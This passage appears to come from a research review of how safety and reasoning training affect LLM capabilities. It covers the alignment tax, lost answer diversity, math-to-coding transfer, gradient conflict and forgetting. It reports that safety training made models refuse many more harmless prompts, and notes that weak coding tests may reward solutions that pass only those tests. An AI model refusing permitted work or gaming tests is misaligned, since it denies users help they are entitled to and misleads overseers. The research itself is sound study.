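| Alpha-Align | −2.0 | −5.5 | −9.0 |
| PPO | −1.8 | −3.4 | −1.1 |
| GRPO | −1.7 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The five existing methods lowered the average in 14 of 15 cases, by about 3 points overall. That is a tenth of the drop DirectRefusal caused in s1.1-32B on its three tests. The smallest changes mean little, because a single AIME problem moves the average by two-thirds of a point. The 14 losses are also weaker evidence than they look, because all the methods at a given model size are compared with the same baseline score. If the original model had a lucky run, every method at that size would appear harmful.

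Coding suffered most clearly in the 7-billion-parameter model. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8 before safety training to between 29.5 and 36.1 across the six methods. With SAVeR², it fell to 33.7, even though the model's average score barely changed. SAVeR²'s good averages don't show that safety training alone avoids a loss of capability, because Sun and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and coding problems at the same time and removed the part of each safety update that conflicted with that training.

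The alignment tax did not appear to shrink with size in these models. Alpha-Align lowered the largest model's average score by more than four times as much as the smallest's. However, the smallest model had fewer points to lose, with an average of 46 before training compared with 73 for the largest.

Safety training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, which tests of mathematics and coding don't measure. When Sun and colleagues tried harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the original DeepSeek model refused 4.7% of them and the version trained with STAR-1 refused 35%. Adding harmless prompts to the SAVeR² training cut its refusal rate from 47.7% to 22.3%, but also lowered the average on two safety tests from 99.0 to 96.0.

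### Less varied answers

Training can reduce the variety in a model's answers without reducing its accuracy. This matters because one way to check whether an answer is reliable is to ask the model the same question several times. If the answers conflict, they are probably unreliable.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested this method by sampling ten answers from a post-trained model to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA. On 40% of the questions, all ten were similar enough in wording to count as one answer. When Liu compared meaning instead, the figure was 79%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5, which makes word choice more random, lowered the 40% only to 38%.

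The method can't work on those questions. Disagreement is zero whether the model is right or wrong, so it can't be used to tell which answers to trust.

Liu attributes the loss of variety to alignment, mainly because the base version of Qwen3-14B gave a single answer on 1.0% of questions and the finished version on 28.5%. But Qwen3's post-training included much more than alignment. A better test used Zephyr, an open model whose developers released a version from each training stage. The rate of single-answer questions was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Preference training does seem to reduce variety, but here it raised the rate by only 2.5 percentage points. The rate was 0.5% for Tulu 3, whose developers used DPO followed by RLVR, so the effect evidently depends a great deal on how developers train the model.

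The model's uncertainty can still show in its token entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Liu measured how well token entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.60 on the questions with only one answer and 0.72 on arithmetic word problems. Keeping only the half of the arithmetic answers with the least uncertainty raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%.

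None of this measures calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Liu cites earlier research in which RLHF affected calibration, but also a study in which instruction tuning improved the confidence that models express in words. The fall in self-judgement in *To Mix or To Merge* followed RL on five domains, so it can't be attributed to safety training in particular.

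Bai and colleagues found that their largest model did better at coding with RLHF than without it, even when given 100 attempts at each problem. They tested this because a model with less varied outputs might repeat the same mistakes across attempts. They tried ten combinations of sampling settings and used the best one for each number of attempts.

### When preference training improves a skill

Anthropic's large models improved at coding after RLHF that included almost no code, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models improved at reasoning during an RLHF stage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore goes too far in defining the safety tax as a loss that follows "inevitably" from safety training. However, how much a model can improve depends on the training it has already had.

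Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, compared preference training that starts from a pretrained model with training that starts from a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used both versions of five models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and several coding models. For each model they built two sets of preferred and rejected programs, one based on whether the code works and runs efficiently and the other on qualities such as readability and style. They then trained each model with SFT on the preferred programs, followed by either DPO or BoNBoN, which teaches a model to imitate the best of several answers it might have given.

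Pretrained models gained the most. Llama 3 improved by 42%, relative to its starting score, on tests of whether code works. But the pretrained models still scored below the fine-tuned ones, so they gained much of this improvement by learning what ordinary instruction tuning would have taught them. Among models that were already fine-tuned, preference training improved the results on working code only 51% of the time, with an average relative gain of 4.9%. It improved code quality 53% of the time, with an average relative gain of 10.6%.

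Some models got much worse. The pretrained CodeLlama did 40% worse at writing working code, although training on the other preference data raised its code quality by 75%. The 40% loss isn't an alignment tax in the usual sense, because this training was meant to make the code work better and didn't. Sivapiran and Uddin found that models that got worse during SFT usually did badly in the end, which gives an early warning of such failures.

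The starting model also helps explain why Anthropic's results look so much better than those for reasoning models. Preference training can teach a base model to recognize the task a test sets. A finished reasoning model can already do this, so training it on refusals does little for its mathematics and can easily disrupt what it has learned.

There is less evidence on how much capability today's largest models lose. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones, and most of the recent experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The main exception is an experiment in which Sun and colleagues used SAVeR² to train the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The model's score for reasoning safely about harmful prompts rose from 38.0 to 73.0, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

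## Does training on mathematics make a model worse at coding?

Training on mathematics has made models worse at coding in some experiments and better in others. In one, RL on a number game cut a model's coding score by more than half. In others, RL on mathematics alone raised scores on programming-contest problems by several points. The clearest losses appear on tests of short, easy programs, where the prompt and the answer format can greatly change the score.

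### Losses in Qwen2.5-7B

The main evidence of a loss comes from Li and colleagues. They trained the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on mathematics alone. In a separate experiment, their puzzle-trained model scored from 3.0 to 64.4 on MBPP, depending on the prompt template.

They used two training sets of 10,000 problems each. DeepScaleR is a varied collection of mathematics problems. CountDown is a number game in which the model must combine a few given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. These are the coding scores:

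| Model and training data | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model before training | 70.1 | 64.8 | 67.5 |
| After DeepScaleR | 82.0 | 39.2 | 60.6 |
| After CountDown | 23.8 | 35.4 | 29.6 |
| After both | 66.5 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| Chat model before training | 82.9 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| After DeepScaleR | 78.0 | 53.6 | 65.8 |
| After CountDown | 79.9 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| After both | 80.5 | 54.4 | 67.4 |

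The average fell in all six cases. Li and colleagues suggest that mathematics training may hinder coding because the two require different kinds of reasoning.

This explanation doesn't fit the base model's results with DeepScaleR. The model's HumanEval score rose by 12 points while its MBPP score fell by 26. Both tests involve writing short Python functions, so a model that had lost that ability should have done worse on both.

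A difference between the two prompts is a more likely cause. The HumanEval question includes the training template's instruction to put the answer between a particular pair of markers. The MBPP question doesn't, and it comes after three solved examples that put the code between different markers. After thousands of rewards for using one format, the model may have written correct MBPP programs in a form that the marking program couldn't read. Part of the gain on HumanEval may also come from practice with the markers it requires.

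Other runs also produced swings that are hard to explain as changes in skill. Training on CountDown alone lowered the base model's MBPP score from 64.8 to 35.4, yet adding CountDown to DeepScaleR raised the score from 39.2 to 62.0. When Li and colleagues trained the base model on mathematics and logic puzzles together, the pattern reversed, with HumanEval falling to 25.0 and MBPP staying at 64.8.

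The loss from CountDown alone is more worrying because both coding scores fell by a wide margin. CountDown is very narrow, since every answer is a single line of arithmetic. The model went through the same 10,000 problems 12 times, and its score on the game rose from 1% to 77%. We can't tell from the coding scores whether the model forgot some Python or just got used to giving a different kind of answer. The same training lowered the chat model's scores by only 2.3 points on average, so the base model's lack of instruction tuning probably contributed to the loss.

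Most of the chat model's losses are small enough to be noise. After training on CountDown, for example, it solved five fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems. The two exceptions are on MBPP, where it solved 46 fewer of the 500 problems after training on DeepScaleR and 42 fewer after training on both sets. Those drops are too large to attribute to chance in a single test run, although a formatting problem could still explain them.

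### Gains in models that already reason at length

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) found that RL on mathematics improved coding in models that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. They started from two models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen models on answers from its larger model, R1. They planned to do RL on mathematics and coding separately because their system took about 9 minutes to check 1,024 programs but only about 4 seconds to check 1,024 mathematics answers.

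Their mathematics set combined DeepScaleR with another large collection, NuminaMath. They had R1 attempt each problem up to eight times and kept those where its most common answer matched the listed one. They also removed problems that R1 could solve with little reasoning, which left about 49,000. During training, they raised the limit on answer length in steps from about 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. In the last step, they dropped problems that the model being trained already solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts.

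They then trained the same models on 8,520 coding problems. LiveCodeBench v5 contains contest problems from August 2024 to February 2025, and v6 contains problems from the following three months.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before RL | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| After mathematics RL | 65.9 | 52.5 | 44.4 | 37.6 |
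| Then coding RL | 66.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 44.1 |
| 14 billion parameters, before RL | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| After mathematics RL | 76.6 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 50.9 |
| Then coding RL | 75.7 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 54.9 |

RL on mathematics raised the v5 score by 6.8 points in the smaller model and 5.5 in the larger one. (Chen and colleagues also give the larger model's score as 58.9, which would make its gain 5.8.) The gains on the newer v6 problems were about half as large. Each score averages eight answers per coding problem or 64 per AIME problem.

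Chen and colleagues sorted the v5 problems by topic, using an OpenAI model to label those without human labels, and found that mathematics RL raised accuracy on every topic. This suggests that it helped with more than just the coding problems that are really mathematics. The gains were larger for mathematics, counting and combinatorics than for topics such as simulation, text processing and graphs, where the later coding RL added more.

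In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a much better starting model. They used SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 2.2 million of R1's answers, about 1.2 million for mathematics and 1.0 million for coding. Before any RL, it scored 48.8 on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 37.6 for DeepSeek's model of the same size. RL on mathematics then raised its v5 score to 53.5 and its v6 score from 43.8 to 48.0.

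The same company ran both experiments with the same RL problems and models from the same family, so the second is not an independent replication. But it shows that the first result wasn't just a weak starting model catching up. The gain is also well above the effect of changing the temperature at test time, which moved the starting model's v5 score only between 48.5 and 48.9.

The stages of Liu and colleagues' training suggest that RL taught the model to reason better about hard problems, including programming problems, rather than simply to finish before the token limit. In the first stage, which had a limit of 8,000 tokens, the average answer shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, but the coding score hardly moved (48.4 after 1,200 steps). Most of the gain came in the second stage, when the limit rose to 16,000 tokens and answers grew longer again.

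The size of the gain depended on the temperature during RL training. After the second stage, the v5 score was 50.1 with a temperature of 0.6 and 52.1 with 0.85. At the lower temperature, the model tried less varied solutions during training and also improved less in mathematics.

### An SFT comparison without a baseline

Chen and colleagues contrast their gains with the score of OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, which went through SFT on mathematics alone and reached only 19.3 on LiveCodeBench v5. They take this as a sign that SFT in one domain often leads to poor results in others. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model scored 53.1, but this difference does not by itself show that SFT on mathematics lowered the coding score by 34 points.

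OpenMath-Nemotron-14B was made from the base model Qwen2.5-14B, not from DeepSeek's model, according to *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), which introduced it. Chen and colleagues' comparison includes no coding score for that base model, so it doesn't show whether the SFT lowered the score, left it unchanged or raised it.

The answer format may also have lowered the score. The first round of SFT used 5.5 million examples with three fixed prompts, none of them for programming contests. About 1.7 million of these examples contained Python for the model to run as a tool during a calculation, but the researchers had replaced the usual markers around the code with tool-call markers. Chen and colleagues' program for checking solutions looks for an ordinary Python code block, so a model that had learned to use tool-call markers could lose points for correct programs.

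Studies that did measure a starting score differ on whether SFT on mathematics harms coding. Both of Huan and colleagues' SFT models got worse on LiveCodeBench. In *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), SFT on 5,000 mathematics solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 58.5 to 62.2 on HumanEval and from 44.1 to 49.6 on MBPP. But it lowered the model's GPQA score from 43.4 to 10.1, and even its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 65.8.

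### Gains that aren't specific to mathematics

A gain in coding after mathematics training may not come from the mathematics, because almost any RL might help a base model that has never learned to answer questions properly. Yin and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts and the reward while keeping the RL algorithm and the number of prompts the same.

One version of each model was trained with RLVR on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, and another with RLHF on 5,000 chat prompts that had no correct answers to check against.

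| Model and training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base before training | 58.5 | 44.1 |
| After RL on mathematics | 82.9 | 61.1 |
| After RL on chat | 82.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base before training | 32.9 | 43.1 |
| After RL on mathematics | 87.2 | 65.7 |
| After RL on chat | 90.2 | 63.7 |

The two kinds of training had nearly the same effect on HumanEval, and mathematics had a small advantage on MBPP. Most of the improvement therefore can't be due to anything special about mathematics. It also took little training, since the smaller model reached 83.5 on HumanEval with only 1,000 chat prompts.

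The scores before training also suggest that the models already had much of this ability. The larger base model scored far lower on HumanEval than the smaller one, more likely because of how it responded to the prompt than because it was worse at programming. Yin and colleagues argue that RL improved reasoning rather than formatting, because formatting alone caused the base model to get only 1.8% of MATH500 problems wrong. But that analysis covers mathematics answers, and formatting may have been a much bigger problem in the coding tests.

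This makes the NVIDIA results better evidence that mathematics in particular can help. The starting models in those experiments had already learned to solve contest problems with long reasoning, so RL had less hidden ability to bring out. But neither experiment included a comparison run on chat or another subject.

Smaller experiments have mostly found slight gains or no change:

- In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), the researchers were looking for an "alignment tax" on other skills after RL on mathematics. All the RL methods they tried left HumanEval scores the same or slightly higher.
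- In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), models trained on mathematics did about as well as before on their first attempt at LiveCodeBench problems. A version trained by RL on conversations with a teacher improved more than before when it received test results and could try again.
- *ROSS* (2026) describes further training of the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on answers that the model had generated itself. Training on mathematics raised all the scores measured in other domains, including code generation.

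### Does training on coding make a model worse at mathematics?

The reverse effect also seems to depend on the starting model. Li and colleagues trained both versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 12,000 coding problems:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | CountDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model before training | 56.4 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| After coding RL | 50.8 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Chat model before training | 69.0 | 13.3 | 24.4 |
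| After coding RL | 72.0 | 16.7 | 22.6 |

The AIME differences are one question each, and the chat model's gain of 3 points on MATH500 is within the range of chance. The base model's loss of 5.6 points is less likely to be chance, but Li and colleagues explain it by the format of the model's answers rather than by forgetting. In its outputs, they found that the rigid structure of the coding data had carried over to other tasks, which made it harder for the marking program to find the answers.

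Chen and colleagues trained two models with RL on coding just after RL on mathematics, which made this a fair test of whether coding practice would undo the mathematics training. The models' scores changed by at most 1 point on either AIME exam, which means little because Chen and colleagues estimate the standard error of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points. *ROSS* also found mixed changes after training on code, with AIME 2025 down by 1.8 points, AIME 2026 up by 1.6 and another competition up by 2.7.

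Training on mathematics may help coding more than training on coding helps mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used RL to train small models to pick the best of several proposed solutions. Training a model to pick mathematics solutions steadily improved its ability to pick programs, while training on programs brought only small, unstable gains in mathematics.

The researchers suggest two reasons why RL on code was less effective. Tests can miss a bug or reject a correct program for a trivial reason, so the reward is less reliable than one based on checking a numerical answer. Judging a program also requires considering many things at once, such as unusual inputs and running time. Chen and colleagues ran into the first problem when they added coding problems with weak tests to their training. Accuracy dropped suddenly partway through, perhaps because the model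 had learned solutions that passed only the weak tests.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, found a conflict in pretraining too. With the total amount of text held constant, including standalone program code lowered mathematics scores by 14% on average, and by much more on hard problems than on easy ones. Including mathematics raised scores on contest programming but lowered them by 6% on MBPP.

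### Which mathematics problems help coding?

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, tried to trace a model's coding ability back to individual training examples. Removing each example and training again would take far too long, so they used influence functions, which estimate what would happen if one example counted slightly more. The influence of a training example $z$ is

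$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ is the training loss on the example, and $f$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to correct answers on a sample of problems.

In the formula, the negative gradient of $L$ is the direction in which training on the example pushes the parameters. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss on the whole training set, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where it would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The gradient of $f$ is the direction that makes correct answers more probable. If the adjusted push points partly in that direction, the influence is positive.

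Kou and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B with SFT on a mixture of short mathematics solutions and coding examples, and estimated each example's influence on the model's MBPP performance. Python examples helped most, as expected. Among the mathematics examples, the most helpful were written in symbols, such as those that introduce an unknown $x$. Competition problems helped more than everyday word problems, and harder competition problems helped more than easier ones.

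They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 of R1's long answers. Hard mathematics problems again had the most positive influence on coding, but among the coding problems, the easy ones helped most. Kou and colleagues suggest that the model learns the logic from hard mathematics, while simple programs make the structure and syntax of code easier to learn.

To check these estimates, they made a new training set of the same size, replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones. They also made a set with the opposite replacements. These are the LiveCodeBench scores:

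| Training set | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.8 | 45.3 |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | 35.3 | 45.5 |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 30.0 | 43.8 |

The order is the same for both models, but the improvement over the original set is small. LiveCodeBench had 400 problems at the time, so the smaller model solved about six more and the larger model about one more. The replacements also changed both the mathematics and the code, so we can't tell from the scores how much the harder mathematics contributed.

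The style of the solutions mattered too. R1 often tries another approach after finding the right answer, which other researchers have criticised as overthinking. When Kou and colleagues cut these passages from the training data, the smaller model's score fell from 33.8 to 32.0 on LiveCodeBench and from 77.2 to 73.8 on MATH500. Checking an answer by a second method is useful in both domains, so it is plausibly one of the skills that transfer between them.

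Kou and colleagues concentrated on examples with positive influence, so they can rank the mathematics problems that help but can't tell whether mathematics training helps or harms on balance. They also left the model's attention layers out of the influence calculation, and their measure $f$ tracks how probable the model finds known correct answers, not how many problems it solves.

### Why the results differ

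The experiments below measured coding before and after training on mathematics alone. Changes are in percentage points.

| Study | Starting model | Method | Mathematics data | Change in coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | RLVR | DeepScaleR | HumanEval +11.9, MBPP −25.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | RLVR | CountDown | HumanEval −46.3, MBPP −29.4 |
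| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, chat | RLVR | DeepScaleR | HumanEval −4.9, MBPP −9.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, chat | RLVR | CountDown | HumanEval −3.1, MBPP −1.6 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, base | RLVR | Competition problems | HumanEval +24.4, MBPP +17.0 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, base | RLVR | Competition problems | HumanEval +54.3, MBPP +22.6 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, base | SFT | Worked solutions | HumanEval +3.7, MBPP +5.5 |
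| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 7B | RLVR | DeepScaleR and NuminaMath | LiveCodeBench v5 +6.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 14B | RLVR | DeepScaleR and NuminaMath | LiveCodeBench v5 +5.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT on mathematics and code | RLVR | Same as Chen and colleagues | LiveCodeBench v5 +4.7 |

The choice of mathematics problems can't fully explain why the results differ. Li et al. and Chen et al. both trained models related to Qwen2.5 on problems from DeepScaleR, using the same family of RL algorithms, yet one team found losses and the other found gains.

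The starting models and the tests were different, and both probably matter. NVIDIA's models could already present a program, so RL on mathematics could improve their reasoning without having to teach them a format. Better reasoning can also raise scores more on LiveCodeBench than on MBPP, because the hard part of a contest problem is often finding a method, while the difficulty of an MBPP problem may be little more than writing a short function in the expected form.

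Yin and colleagues also started from base models and used easy tests, but they found large gains, so those two conditions aren't enough to produce a loss. They used a chat-style prompt for HumanEval and MBPP, whereas Li and colleagues' MBPP prompt showed a different answer format from the one their models had used in training. That mismatch is the best explanation for the collapse on MBPP after DeepScaleR, but it isn't certain, because Yin and colleagues also used newer Qwen models and a different RL algorithm.

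Training on CountDown damaged the base model much more than training on DeepScaleR did, so narrow training data is probably a risk in itself, at least for a model that hasn't yet learned to follow varied instructions. The chat model trained on DeepScaleR is the most likely to have lost coding skill, because it got worse on both tests even though its training problems were varied. Retesting it on MBPP with a prompt that asks for the answer in the format used in training would show how much of its 9-point drop came from lost coding skill.

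## Why does training on one skill change another?

A language model uses many of the same parameters for mathematics, coding and conversation. Training on one skill changes parameters that the others depend on, and the direction of the change determines whether the others get better or worse.

### The first-order rule

Write $L_A(\theta)$ for the loss on task A, a number that gets lower as a model with parameters $\theta$ does better on the task. The gradient $g_A$ lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. A training step on A moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction:

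$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g_A,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on another task B changes by roughly its own slope times the distance moved:

$$L_B(\theta_{\text{new}}) - L_B(\theta) \approx g_B \cdot (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta) = -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

The inner product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. If it is positive, a step on A also reduces B's loss, which is positive transfer. If it is negative, the step increases B's loss. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) count a negative inner product as a gradient conflict.

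For example, a model with only two parameters might have $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The inner product is $1 \times (-0.6) + 0 \times 0.8 = -0.6$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a training step on A lowers A's loss by 0.1 and changes B's loss by $-0.1 \times (-0.6) = +0.06$. The conflict comes entirely from the first parameter, because lowering it helps A and harms B. If $g_B$ were $(0.6, 0.8)$, B's loss would fall by 0.06, and if $g_B$ were $(0, 1)$, B's loss would hardly change.

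Researchers often divide the inner product by the product of the two gradients' lengths. This gives their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Both gradients in the example have length 1, so their cosine similarity is also −0.6.

### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that the slope of B's loss stays the same throughout the step. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, use an exact version that holds for a parameter change $\delta$ of any size, as long as the loss is smooth:

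$$L_B(\theta + \delta) - L_B(\theta) = g_B \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} \bar{H}_B\, \delta.$$

Here $\bar{H}_B$ is a weighted average of the curvature of B's loss along the path from the old parameters to the new ones. Suppose this curvature is 10 along the first parameter in the example. The step is $\delta = (-0.1, 0)$, so the extra term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times 0.01 = 0.05$, and B's loss rises by 0.11 instead of 0.06. Doubling the step would double the first term but quadruple the second.

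Curvature matters most when the model has just finished training on B. Almost any move away from a minimum of B's loss raises that loss, and where the curvature is high, even a small move can raise it a lot. The first-order rule wrongly predicts that training on something else will do no harm, because the slope at the minimum is zero in every direction.

The rule differs from real training in other ways. Common optimisers rescale the step for each parameter, so the model doesn't move exactly along the gradient. In RL, the gradient comes from a limited sample of the model's own answers, which change as it learns. And a small rise in loss doesn't always lower a benchmark score.

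### Where the conflicts are

Ding and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B by RL on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. They then briefly trained it on mathematics again.

| Training so far | Mathematics | Coding | Question answering | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 29.6 | 60.6 | 82.4 |
| Coding | 59.6 | 52.7 | 60.9 | 82.4 |
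| + mathematics | 66.5 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 81.4 |
| + question answering | 59.9 | 51.0 | 62.3 | 81.8 |
| + creative writing | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 |
| + mathematics again | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 |

Training on question answering lowered the model's mathematics score by 6.6 points, and training on creative writing lowered it by another 2.2. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on question answering first and mathematics second, its question-answering score fell by only 0.3. The first-order rule can't easily explain this asymmetry, because $g_A \cdot g_B$ is the same whichever task comes first. Curvature can explain it, since one task's loss may be much more sensitive to changes in the weights than the other's.

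In a separate run on all four domains at once, the cosine between the whole-model gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero, which gave no sign of the damage. But a cosine near zero can result when conflict in some parts of the model cancels agreement in others. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP module, which processes each token separately. The two gradients consistently opposed each other in some of these modules and agreed in others. Cai and colleagues also found that conflict between chat and mathematics varied widely across modules.

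The neurons that change most during training are mostly different for different domains, which is some evidence against the idea that the damage comes from two domains rewriting the same neurons. Ding and colleagues took the 10% of MLP neurons in each layer that each domain's training had changed most. The overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets.

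The overlap was much greater among the neurons that were most active while the model answered questions. For mathematics and question answering it was 0.515, so the two shared about two-thirds of their most active neurons. Training on question answering can therefore make the model worse at mathematics by changing neurons that mathematics relies on, even if mathematics training had barely changed them. Creative writing shared the fewest of its most active neurons with the other domains.

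The direction of the changes also mattered. When training on coding and training on mathematics both changed a neuron substantially, they mostly changed it in the same direction. This is consistent with the 16-point gain in mathematics from training on coding alone. Training on mathematics and training on question answering changed neurons in opposite directions in layers 3–6 and in similar directions in layers 14–21.

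Ding and colleagues then tried to restore the lost mathematics performance without further training. They scored each neuron by how active it was in both domains, how much question-answering training had changed it, and how much that change opposed the earlier change from mathematics training. Resetting the top 1.3% of neurons to their values before question-answering training raised the mathematics score from 59.9 to 61.3, recovering a fifth of the loss. Resetting a random 1.3% lowered it to 59.5. A larger reset, of 9.8% of units and including parts of the attention modules, raised the mathematics score to 63.7 and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.1.

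These results locate the conflict only roughly. Choosing neurons by activity alone worked as well as using the full score if each layer kept the same share of the resets. The random control was for the smaller reset, and each result comes from a single training run.

Curvature measurements partly support the explanation. Just after mathematics training, the mathematics loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply along the direction of the larger reset as along random directions. But by the end of question-answering training, the curvature along that direction was negative, so we can't determine from a measurement at one point how much of the total damage came from curvature.

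### Interference between successive updates

A later update can undo the effect of an earlier one even if the two are at right angles, meaning their inner product is zero. Suppose the log-probability of a token depends on two parameters as $x - y$. If one update raises only $x$ and the next raises only $y$ by the same amount, the log-probability returns to its original value.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, looked for this kind of reversal in Qwen3-4B. In each of 32 repetitions, they made one RL update on two mathematics problems and then another on two chat prompts, with four answers per prompt. They updated only the last block of the network and its output layer, which hold 2.5% of the parameters. They tracked the probabilities of fixed answers to other mathematics problems.

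For each token in those answers, let $u$ be the change in log-probability from the mathematics update and $d$ the change from the chat update. If $u$ is negative and $d$ is positive, the chat update has partly reversed the mathematics update. Lin and colleagues multiplied the sizes of the two changes for each such token, counted every other token as zero, and averaged over all tokens. A token whose log-probability went from −1.0 to −1.3 and then to −1.1 would contribute $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$.

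They then measured how much the chat update lowered the probability of answers to a separate set of mathematics problems. This damage had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the amount of reversal (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69). Its correlation with gradient conflict was −0.19 for the whole model and −0.22 when they counted conflicts module by module, so neither measure of conflict predicted the damage. Some repetitions showed substantial damage even though their gradients were well aligned.

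The evidence is only suggestive. The interval almost reaches zero, and each repetition covers only two updates. The measure of damage is also questionable, because the model wrote the fixed answers itself. Some of them were presumably wrong, and making a wrong answer less probable isn't a loss of mathematical ability.

Over thousands of steps, though, small reversals could add up. Lin and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on equal parts mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 33.1 to 26.0, even though a quarter of the training examples were coding problems. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a correction aimed at reversals raised the average score over the four domains from 36.0 to 37.4, which is weak evidence that the reversals cause some of the loss.

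### Forgetting and rigidity

Training a model on two domains in sequence can cause two problems. The model may forget the earlier domain, or the earlier training may make it learn the later domain less well than it otherwise would. Cai and colleagues call this second problem rigidity.

They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B by RLVR on about 8,500 mathematics problems and by RL with a reward model on 7,500 chat prompts, going through each set twice. These are the averages over three tests in each domain:

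| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |

To measure forgetting, compare the score in the earlier domain with the score after training on that domain alone. Chat lost 6.9 points when mathematics followed it, and mathematics lost 1.3 when chat followed. To measure rigidity, make the same comparison for the later domain. Chat ended 9.6 points lower when mathematics came before it, and mathematics ended 0.9 lower when chat came before it. (Cai and colleagues give the last gap as 1.3, but their scores imply 0.9.)

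The result for mathematics isn't good evidence of rigidity. The model trained on chat first did slightly better on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Its average was lower only because of AIME, where the gap was little more than one question. With four passes through the chat data instead of two, the model reached 61.6 after mathematics training, higher than with mathematics training alone.

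Cai and colleagues explain rigidity in terms of token entropy, the spread of a model's next-token probabilities. The entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%. Their RL method compares several answers to the same prompt and pushes the model towards the better ones. If the answers are nearly identical, the model has little to learn from comparing them.

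Entropy usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. A model trained on mathematics first began chat training with less varied answers, and its entropy on chat prompts stayed below that of a model trained only on chat. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the domain that keeps answers varied.

This is a plausible explanation, but they observed the entropy rather than changing it while keeping everything else the same. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B also count against a general rule. That model scored 29.2 in chat after chat training alone and 31.0 when mathematics came first, so it showed no rigidity on average. Forgetting, on the other hand, was severe. When mathematics training followed chat, the chat score fell to −0.1. (One of the chat tests has a scale that goes down to −100.)

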